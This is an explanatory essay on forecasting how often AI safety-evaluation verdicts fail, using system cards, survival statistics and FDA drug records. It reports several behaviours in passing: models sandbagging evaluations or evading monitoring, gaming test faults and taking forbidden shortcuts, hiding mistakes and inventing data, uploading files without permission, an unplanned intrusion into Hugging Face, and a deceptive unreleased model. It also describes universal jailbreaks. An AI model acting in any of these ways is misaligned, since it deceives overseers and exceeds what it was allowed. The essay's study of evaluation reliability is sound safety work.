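# Forecasting how often AI safety evaluations fail, compared with judging each model

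## Safety evaluations, verdicts and the two kinds of forecast

A safety evaluation is a set of tests meant to show whether an AI model could contribute to serious harm, and whether its safeguards would prevent that harm. Developers of the most capable models run such tests before a major release, usually with some help from outside testers. The evaluation ends in a *verdict*, which is a conclusion about that one model. For example, a verdict might be that the model cannot yet give a novice real help with a biological weapon, or that its safeguards will hold against people who seek that help.

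Some verdicts will prove wrong. A forecaster can estimate how likely each one is to be wrong, or what share of a group will be, much as an insurer estimates how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which. Whether the group forecast is more reliable depends partly on how evaluators reach their verdicts and how those verdicts go wrong.

### From test scores to a verdict

According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, a model's danger depends on how much closer it brings a particular person or group to a particular harm. A high score on a hard test does not by itself make a model dangerous. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges. A developer therefore has to set a *capability threshold*, which specifies how much help is too much, and for whom.

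OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds in three domains. It covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In July 2026 the company applied these thresholds to GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna). It published the results in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is the public report on testing that accompanies a model.

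| Domain | High | Critical | Verdict on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | High, not Critical |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | High, not Critical |
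| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully | Below High |

These definitions may change. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

People at OpenAI review the test scores and decide the verdict. Each automated test has an *indicative threshold*, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff report the scores, and any doubts about the tests, to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. It makes a recommendation,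 which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at Critical needs them while it is still in development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework that ties its practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

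In biology, for example, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for the High threshold and compared the models with human experts. Sol scored 55.5% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions, above the indicative threshold of 31%, which about one in five experts reaches. On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored 43.5%, below the 54% threshold. At least one model in the family exceeded each of the two remaining thresholds. With three of four exceeded, OpenAI decided to treat all three models as High as a precaution, but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. For Critical, it ran three tests of biological design. No model reached any of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that none was Critical. But two of those three thresholds were matters of opinion, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own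 specialists.

The case against a Critical rating in cybersecurity relies heavily on one open-ended exercise. OpenAI had Sol spend days trying to find and exploit flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and made partial progress toward exploiting some of them, but it never produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI took this as evidence for a High rating rather than a Critical one. It also judged Terra and Luna not Critical, because they are smaller and less capable than Sol on related tests. If the exercise missed something Sol can do, the case against rating Terra and Luna Critical is weaker too.

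Because the models count as High, OpenAI also had to judge their safeguards, and the evidence was mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found *universal jailbreaks* for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. These attacks defeat the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones the institute reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones, but OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for general release.

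### Why a reassuring verdict can be wrong

A cautious verdict can be wrong, and the precautionary High rating in biology may be. Mistakes have graver consequences when the verdict is reassuring (not Critical, below High, safeguards sufficient). Completing a dangerous task shows that a model is capable of it, but a model may also be capable of tasks it failed in testing. OpenAI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

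Testers may fail to get a model's best work out of it. Trying to do so is called *elicitation*, and its details can change the results substantially. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions and an indicative threshold of 80%. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% without any adjustment for questions it refused to answer, but 83.8%, above the threshold, when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct. To limit the problem, OpenAI aims to test versions that hardly ever refuse, with the best supporting software available at the time.

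Another weakness is that a test samples only a few tasks to represent a much larger danger, and the dangerous task may be one that nobody tried. The UK institute looked for signs that Sol would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed case when it left the model unprompted, but warned that it had covered a limited range of scenarios. CSIS points out that a safe test cannot fully reproduce some settings, such as a classified network or a real crisis. Such gaps can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The institute tested Sol's hacking on simulated networks that were smaller and simpler than those of real companies, which if anything would overstate what Sol could do against real ones.

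A verdict can also be correct when it is issued and become wrong months later. Users write better prompts, connect the model to new tools, let it run for longer or train it further on their own data. Any of these changes may bring out an ability that the testers could not have seen.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Deliberately underperforming on an evaluation is called *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and saw no drop in accuracy, which is mildly reassuring. Apollo also found that Sol mentioned being under evaluation less often than a version of GPT-5.5 did. This is harder to interpret, because Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often but mention them less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, the company's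 first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

A measurement can also be unreliable because the model cheats. METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a software task a model can complete on its own, found that Sol exploited faults in the tests or took forbidden shortcuts so often that METR did not consider its estimate robust. It instead used other results and incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. That judgement is relevant to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but it is not enough to support the stronger verdict, "below High", which OpenAI bases on its own suite of research and engineering tasks.

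None of this shows that the verdicts on GPT-5.6 were wrong. Twelve days after the system card came out, OpenAI disclosed that Sol was among the models behind an unplanned intrusion into another AI company during an internal test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI still rated Sol High, not Critical, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Whether such an episode counts against a verdict depends on the agreed definition of failure.

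### Forecasting one verdict and forecasting many

Suppose developers issue twenty reassuring verdicts in a year. An *individual forecast* is a probability that one particular verdict will prove wrong, such as 8% for the cybersecurity verdict on a certain model. An *aggregate forecast* is an estimate of how many verdicts in the group, or what share of them, will prove wrong, such as two of the twenty, or 10%. The share is meaningful only if someone has first defined which verdicts belong to the group.

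Developers already make aggregate forecasts, though about conversations rather than verdicts. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the new replies. From those labels, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, without having to predict which ones.

Two qualities make individual forecasts good. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the verdicts to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten should fail. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to the verdicts that fail than to those that hold. The *Brier score* responds to both. It is the mean squared gap between probability and outcome,

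$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to failure number $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that verdict failed and 0 if it held. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of the twenty verdicts will fail, and two of the verdicts do. Ann gives every verdict a 10% chance of failing. Ben gives five verdicts a 40% chance each and the other fifteen 0%. Cara gives the same five a 90% chance each and the other fifteen 50%. Both failures are among the five.

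| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes: 2 of 20 is 10% | No | (2 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.09 |
| Ben | Yes: 2 of 5 is 40%, 0 of 15 is 0% | Yes | (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 20 = 0.06 |
| Cara | No | Yes, exactly as well as Ben | (2 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.25) / 20 = 0.31 |

Ben's score is 0.03 better than Ann's, entirely because of his better discrimination. Cara ranks the verdicts in the same order as Ben, but her score is worse than the 0.25 anyone would get by answering 50% every time.

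Ann's probabilities add up to two expected failures, and two verdicts failed, so her aggregate forecast had no error. But she could not distinguish the verdicts that would fail from those that would hold. An error in a share and a Brier score measure success at different tasks, so comparing the two numbers will not show which kind of forecast is better.

### What "more reliable" could mean

Someone who calls aggregate forecasts more reliable may mean that aggregate outcomes are easier to predict. A single verdict either holds or fails, whereas the share of failures in a large group may change little from year to year. Probability theory gives the conditions under which the share is stable, but we need records of past failures to learn whether safety evaluations meet them, and in particular whether failures happen separately or together. House fires in a city mostly happen separately, but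 verdicts that rely on the same exercise, as those on Sol, Terra and Luna do, may fail together.

The claim might instead be about the people who make the forecasts. A specialist who has spent weeks with a model may be overconfident in her verdict on it, yet estimate realistically how many such verdicts in a hundred are wrong. Establishing this requires experiments, not a theorem. The experiments must ask people both kinds of question about the same material, and the experimenter must know the right answers.

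The claim could instead be that a company or regulator would make wiser decisions about which models to release or withhold if it used failure rates rather than a judgement of each model. Evidence for this would have to compare the decisions that each kind of forecast leads to and how much harm the mistakes do, because a missed hazard and a needless delay are not equally harmful.

Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the other two. The share of evaluations that fail could be steady while people guess it badly because they lack records. Even if they guessed it well, a board reviewing one model would still want to know whether that model's evaluation was one of the failures.

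## What a failure rate of safety evaluations counts

Suppose a regulator asks what fraction of deployed models will later show hidden dangerous capabilities. Two analysts could answer 7% and 25% from the same records without either making an arithmetic error. They may have counted different units, accepted different events as failures, or tracked the models for different lengths of time. They may also disagree about whose judgment is enough to establish that a model is dangerous. A forecast of the rate means little until someone settles these points.

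### Models, versions and verdicts

A single model name often covers several models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, included a fast model, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking, smaller versions of each, and a router that picked one for each request. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also describes a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which ran the reasoning model with extra computation. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good enough guide. Anyone counting models has to decide whether GPT-5 is one model or half a dozen, and whether the "pro" setting has its own verdict.

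A name can also cover versions released at different times. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, while Codex (its coding tool) and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. OpenAI issued separate verdicts on the August versions. If someone finds a dangerous ability in the August Sol, the July Sol may not have it, and a count that merges the two could attribute the failure to the wrong verdict.

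Counting verdicts, each about one version and one kind of risk, is safer than counting models, because a model's verdict on biology can hold while its verdict on cybersecurity fails. The failure rate per model also depends partly on how failures cluster. Suppose developers release 20 models, each with three reassuring verdicts, and later evidence reverses four of those verdicts, two of them on the same model. The failure rate is then 15% per model (3 of 20) and 6.7% per verdict (4 of 60). If the four reversals had fallen on four different models, the rate per model would have been 20%, and the rate per verdict would still have been 6.7%.

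The denominator of the failure rate should include only reassuring verdicts. If OpenAI rates a model High in biology, that rating can't later turn out to have missed a High capability. But the same model may still have reassuring verdicts on the Critical threshold and on its safeguards. So not every model has three verdicts to count, and a developer that adds thresholds will lower its failure rate if the new verdicts are easy to get right.

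A failure rate can also be based on conversations, as when OpenAI estimated how many of Sol's replies would break its policies. Such rates are useful for common misbehaviour but are a poor measure of whether a verdict was right, because a model can hold millions of harmless conversations and still be able to help the one user who wants to build a weapon.

### Wrong verdicts and exposed verdicts

A *false negative* is a reassuring verdict on a model that in fact has the hazard, whether or not anyone ever finds out. A *reversal* is a reassuring verdict that later evidence publicly contradicts. A regulator would like to know how many verdicts are false negatives, but can only count reversals. If every reversal exposes a real false negative, then

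$$r = w \times e,$$

where $r$ is the share of reassuring verdicts that reverse during the follow-up period, $w$ is the share that are false negatives, and $e$ is the share of those false negatives that come to light in the period. Take the 6.7% of verdicts from the example. If a third of false negatives come to light within a year, 20% of the verdicts were wrong. If nine in ten do, only 7.4% were. Nobody has measured $e$ for AI models. A reversal can also be a false alarm, and correcting a rate for imperfect tests in both directions takes further arithmetic.

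Much of $e$ depends on what companies choose to publish. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had misbehaved, the earliest from the previous October. Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. OpenAI has now set its own deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to publish, twelve for those needing a minor investigation, and longer for complicated ones. If more faults become public as a result, the reversal rate could rise without the evaluations getting worse.

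Most of those six cases would not be reversals anyway. For example, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, and models hid mistakes and invented missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is bad behaviour, but it contradicts a verdict only if someone had issued one about it.

It also matters when the model acquired the hazard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models that had only basic supporting software with agents built on the best *scaffolds*, programs that let a model use tools or split a task into steps. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds added almost 40% to the average success rate on a software engineering test in late 2024, when the difference was greatest. New models with basic software did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI could not tell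 whether scaffolds had lost their value or the test had become too easy to show that value.

A dangerous ability that appears a year after release may not have existed on release day. To find out, a tester can run the released version with the tools available at release. If the ability appears, the original verdict was a false negative. If it appears only with newer tools, the verdict was right at release but is now out of date. The retest is imperfect, since AISI says its own methods may generally underestimate what models can do. But it's worth attempting, because false negatives call for better tests before release, while outdated verdicts call for testing again afterwards. A regulator who worries about total harm will want to count both, separately.

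### Waiting long enough

The 15% in the example is calculated as if all 20 models had complete histories. Suppose only 12 of them, including the three that failed, have been out for a full year. Among those 12, the failure rate is 25%. Nobody has reversed a verdict on the other eight, but somebody still might before their first year is over.

Statisticians call such cases *censored*, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known. Counting them as successes makes the failure rate too low. The error grows when developers release models faster, because more of the cases are then too recent to have failed. Dropping them, as in the 25% figure, avoids the error but discards information, because ten months without a reversal is some evidence that a verdict is sound.

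The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each model for as long as anyone has observed it. At each moment when a model fails, the analyst counts how many models had reached that age without failing, and works out what share of them got past it. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated chance of lasting the whole period. The estimated failure rate by time $t$ is

$$F(t) = 1 - \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{f_i}{n_i}\right),$$

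where $f_i$ is the number of models that fail at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation, and not yet failed, just before that age.

Suppose the three failures came 2, 5 and 9 months after release, and the eight newer models have been out for 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 months.

| Age at failure | Models still under observation | Share that got past this age | Estimated share with no failure so far |
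|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18 | 17/18 | 94.4% |
| 5 months | 15 | 14/15 | 88.1% |
| 9 months | 11 | 10/11 | 80.1% |

The estimated failure rate over one year is 19.9%, between the other two figures. At two months, 18 of the 20 models were under observation because the other two were only a month old. By nine months, two models had failed and seven others were too young to have been observed for that long.

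The method assumes that a newer model is as likely to fail at a given age as an older one was. This is doubtful for AI, because newer models are more capable and more people may be looking for their faults. The method also assumes that models stop being observed for reasons unrelated to their risk of failing. This assumption is wrong if a developer quietly retires a model because it suspects a problem, since the model then leaves the record before it would have counted as a failure.

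The length of the follow-up period is also a choice. Even a year is long compared with how quickly newer models are released. OpenAI published its verdicts on GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and had released GPT-6 Astra by early September and GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. As users and testers move to newer models, an old verdict becomes less likely to be reversed, whether or not it was correct.

### Testing the definition on real cases

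A workable definition might count every reassuring verdict that a developer relies on when it releases a particular version of a model to the public, with capabilities and safeguards counted separately in each area of risk. If the developer later issues a new reassuring verdict on the same version, that counts too, with its own starting date. A verdict fails if public evidence contradicts it within twelve months. The developer, a government body or an outside tester who has reproduced the result must confirm the evidence. If the verdict is about a capability, the evidence must show the ability with tools that existed when the developer issued the verdict.

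A jailbreak alone is not a failure under this definition. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. If finding one counted as a failure, the failure rate would be 100% and would not distinguish well-protected models from badly protected ones. Developers also seldom promise that no jailbreak exists. OpenAI judged Sol's safeguards sufficient even though the institute expected to find more ways around them. AISI also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because its answers may be inaccurate or too hard for a novice to understand.

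The effort an attack takes is more informative. For biological misuse, AISI needed about 40 times as much expert effort to find a universal jailbreak in one model as in another released six months earlier. A developer's verdict could state how many hours its safeguards will withstand an expert. Later evidence could contradict that verdict more clearly than one that calls the safeguards "sufficient".

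Fable 5 is a stronger candidate. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. According to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Amazon had reportedly discovered a jailbreak that let Fable search for software vulnerabilities, which the safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after working with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts.

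This counts as a reversal of the verdict on Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It doesn't count as the discovery of a hidden capability, because Anthropic was already restricting Claude Mythos, the same model without the safeguards, to trusted organisations. One could argue for leaving it out, because Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help with malicious activity than other public models did. If Anthropic is right, and the original verdict meant only that releasing Fable would add no serious danger, the verdict held. But the government was concerned enough to act, and Anthropic changed the safeguards. The failure still counts even though Fable was released again, because the new version had added protections and needed a new verdict.

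GPT-5 is harder to classify. At its release, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Because OpenAI had already assumed the risk was high, later evidence of danger cannot reverse that verdict. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered the rating in autumn 2025, although employees had kept finding problematic responses. If so, OpenAI issued a new, reassuring verdict that autumn, and the twelve months run from then.

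Some evidence suggests that the lower rating was wrong. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later judged some of the exchanges "deadly accurate", according to people who spoke to the Journal (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). But OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, and instructions for poisoning one person fall far short of the mass harm that the High threshold covers. Some of the exchanges took place in summer 2025, so they may predate the lower rating, or even GPT-5.

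On this evidence, GPT-5 does not count as a reversal on capability. The sources are anonymous, and nobody has publicly shown that the model gave novices meaningful help with a weapon. The exchanges bear more directly on the safeguards that came with the original High rating, which should have stopped such answers. Counting them as a safeguard failure would require knowing which model wrote each reply.

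The July intrusion into Hugging Face, another AI company, does not yet count against the verdict that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical in cybersecurity. Fried and Sabin describe how OpenAI's models reached the internet, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to limited private data. But Sol was only one of the models involved, and OpenAI kept Sol's rating afterwards. A developer standing by its own rating is weak evidence that the rating is right, which is one reason to let outsiders confirm a failure. The follow-up on Sol runs until July 2027.

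Faults that testers catch before release are not reversals either, and counting them as failures would penalise developers for inviting outside testing. SecureBio, an outside tester of biological risks, describes one such fault in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI had supplied an early variant with its system-level filters switched off, and this variant rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI sent an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

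### Models that never reach the public

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised task and in how it reported its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. CBS News also attributed the decision to safety (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

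GPT-6.1 Astra counts neither as a failure nor as a success, because OpenAI did not issue a reassuring verdict on it and did not deploy it. No one will learn how it would have behaved with millions of users. Releasing it might have shown that the tests were right, or that they exaggerated a minor fault.

A failure rate for deployed models covers only the models that evaluators let through. Suppose 25 models come up for release, evaluators hold back five, and three of the 20 released models later prove hazardous. The failure rate is 15%, and the public record is the same whether the five held-back models were hazardous or harmless. If all five were hazardous, the evaluators caught five of the eight hazardous models. If all five were harmless, the evaluators caught none of the three hazardous models and blocked five harmless ones.

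A company can also lower its failure rate without improving its tests by becoming stricter about which models it releases, because borderline models no longer enter the count. OpenAI has been holding models back more often. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August 2026 until it had the right cybersecurity safeguards, which may have been the first time a leading developer had slowed work on its own model for that reason. A delayed model enters the count when it is released, with whatever verdict it has by then. But a failure rate based on 2025 models may be too high for a company that has since raised its standard, or too low if the newer models are more dangerous.

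### The record for approved drugs

Medicine has a much longer record of products that passed a safety review and later caused concern. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. By February 2017, after a median follow-up of 11.7 years, it had counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new *boxed warnings* (the most prominent warning on an American drug label) and 59 FDA safety communications.

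These 123 events affected 71 drugs, or 32.0%. Events clustered here too, averaging 1.7 per affected drug. Downing and colleagues also estimate that 30.8% of drugs were affected within ten years of approval (95% confidence interval, 25.1% to 37.5%). This estimate has to allow for censoring, because drugs approved after February 2007 had not been on the market ten years when the study ended.

Among the affected drugs, the median time to the first event was 4.2 years. A study that stopped after 2.5 years would have found only a quarter of these drugs, about 18, or 8% of the 222. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, a systematic review, found a longer delay for withdrawals, with a median of ten years from launch to first withdrawal among withdrawn drugs introduced after 1960. Faults in AI models may appear sooner, since a popular model can reach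 millions of users within days, but it isn't safe to assume that one year is enough.

The choice of event matters as much as the length of follow-up. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster process from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took some safety action on 69.2% of them, but only 11.5% received a new boxed warning, and 3.8% left the market for safety reasons. The rate therefore varies 18-fold depending on which event is counted. An earlier JAMA study, cited in the review *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, counted only new boxed warnings and withdrawals, not safety communications. It estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of either over 25 years, which is lower than the 32.0% in Downing and colleagues' study despite the much longer period.

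None of these rates measures how often the FDA made mistakes. A new warning may mean that doctors should use a good drug more carefully. The case of the leukaemia drug Iclusig resembles that of Fable 5. Iclusig left the market in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots and returned two months later, after it was judged to do more good than harm for a narrow group of patients. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, still counts the suspension as a serious safety event. A record of AI verdicts could likewise count a model's withdrawal even if the developer later restores the model, as long as readers don't assume that every event means the decision to release was wrong.

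With 222 drugs, Downing and colleagues could also examine which facts known at approval were associated with later safety events. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others, after adjustment for other characteristics, and those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many. Drugs for psychiatric diseases had 3.8 times as many. Closer monitoring of some drugs could account for part of these associations. Still, a forecaster who uses them can do better than one who gives every new drug the same 32% chance of a safety event.

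No published forecast of the equivalent rate for AI models appears to exist. The closest statements indicate which way evaluations err, but not how often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a gap between models' performance in pre-release tests and in the world, and warns that such tests cannot reveal every way a model might fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people often discover unexpected capabilities after deployment, and that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst risks. "Often" could mean 5% of verdicts or 50%. To estimate the rate, a forecaster would first have to list verdicts with their release dates and reversals, and would probably find only a handful of confirmed failures.

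## When a rate is more predictable than the cases behind it

Even with a complete list of past verdicts and reversals, a forecaster could seldom tell which of next year's verdicts will fail. She might still predict roughly how many will. The usual argument that she can has four premises:

1. Every verdict in a defined group has the same probability $p$ of failing.
2. The forecaster knows $p$.
3. One verdict's failure makes no other failure more or less likely.
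4. The group is large.

If all four premises are true, the share of verdicts that fail will almost certainly be close to $p$. The argument is valid, and it also works when the verdicts have different probabilities of failing. If those probabilities average 10% and the verdicts fail independently, the share of failures varies slightly less than if each probability were exactly 10%. The doubtful premises are that failures are independent and that anyone knows $p$.

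### What correlation does to a large group

Score each verdict 1 if it fails and 0 if it holds. The variance of one score is $p(1-p)$. At $p$ = 10% this is 0.09, which gives a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The share of failures is the average of $n$ such scores, so its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances. There are also $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $r\,p(1-p)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the failures of two verdicts. Therefore

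$$\text{Var(share)} = \frac{n\,p(1-p) + n(n-1)\,r\,p(1-p)}{n^2} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

A correlation of 0 means the failures are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means the verdicts either all fail or all hold. For a correlation $r$ in between, learning that one verdict has failed raises the chance that another has failed from $p$ to $p + r(1-p)$. With $p$ = 10% and $r$ = 0.2, that chance rises to 28%.

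If 50 verdicts each have a $p$ = 10% chance of failing and fail independently, the standard deviation of the share that fail is 4.2 percentage points, so a forecast of 10% will usually be close. If $r$ = 0.2, the bracketed term in the formula equals 10.8 and the standard deviation rises to 13.9 points.

A larger group reduces the variance only up to a point. The variance can also be written as $p(1-p)\,[r + (1-r)/n]$. As the number of verdicts $n$ grows, $(1-r)/n$ shrinks towards zero but $r$ stays the same, so the variance never falls below $r\,p(1-p)$.

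| Number of verdicts | Standard deviation if $r$ = 0 | If $r$ = 0.05 | If $r$ = 0.2 | Effective number if $r$ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 11.4 points | 15.9 points | 3.6 |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 7.9 points | 13.9 points | 4.6 |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 6.8 points | 13.5 points | 5.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.7 points | 13.4 points | 5 |

The last column gives the *effective number* of cases, $n/[1+(n-1)r]$, which is the number of independent verdicts that would produce a share that varies as much. Fifty verdicts with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and no group with that correlation, however large, can be equivalent to more than $1/r$, or five.

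Correlation also makes $p$ harder to learn, because past verdicts are correlated too. Suppose a forecaster uses last year's share of failures to forecast this year's, with 50 verdicts in each year. Her typical error is 6 percentage points if all failures are independent. It is almost 20 points if $r$ = 0.2 within each year and the two years have separate causes of failure.

The standard deviation doesn't show what a bad year looks like. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each verdict has a 5.6% chance of failing, and that in the tenth year a shared fault raises the chance to 50%. The long-run average is 10%, and the correlation between verdicts is almost exactly 0.2. About three verdicts in 50 fail in an ordinary year and about 25 in the bad year, so a forecast of five failures is correct on average but describes neither kind of year. In any given year, the chance that more than a quarter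 of the verdicts fail is about 10%, compared with 0.1% if failures were independent. There is a 59% chance that five years pass without a bad one, in which case the observed failure rate will probably be close to 5.6%.

Two groups with the same $r$ can differ in how often nearly all their members fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined this in the answers of 67 AI models. On open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all the models were wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlation between pairs implied. On multiple-choice questions, they were almost never all wrong. A forecaster who has estimated $r$ from pairs of verdicts may therefore still be too optimistic about the worst year.

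### Why safety evaluations might fail together

Nobody appears to have measured $r$ for safety verdicts, but there are good reasons to expect it to be above zero, most obviously that developers use the same tests. Versions of one virology test by SecureBio appear in the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). If skill at that test poorly predicts skill in a laboratory, all three companies have relied on the same flawed evidence. How much this matters depends on what else they used. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

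Different tests can also share the software that runs and grades them. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked a public ranking of AI agents on airline customer-service tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a certain way. One general-purpose agent program often ended its conversations differently, so only 51% of its attempts were graded, and the rest were recorded as failures without an error message. When Liu graded the missing attempts, the pooled success rate of the nine models that had used this program rose from 30% to 43% on 41 tasks. Some of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, but the rate also rose on tasks that required a change, from 28% to 33%. In a test of hacking, a fault like this would make every model that used the program look safer than it was.

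Testers may also share a practice that holds back every model they examine. Most evaluations limit how many *tokens* (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) a model can use on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a risk threshold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* later measured hacking tasks by how many hours they take a skilled human. It estimated that the leading models complete tasks of about 2 hours 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate with a limit of 50 million.

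Once someone publishes such a result, testers can rerun many old evaluations with a larger limit, and could reverse several reassuring verdicts within weeks. Those verdicts would count as false negatives under the definition in the previous section, because the larger limit was available when the developers issued them. The effect would vary by model and by test. AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones, and that on a set of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cap on time or on the number of turns can also make a score level off, so a level score can be misleading.

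The models themselves may share a fault. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the code that assigned rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes that rewarded the model for its results. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that earns rewards, which would make the reasoning less useful to testers who read it for signs of trouble. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected the model. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if it made the reasoning less useful for one model, it may have done so for all three.

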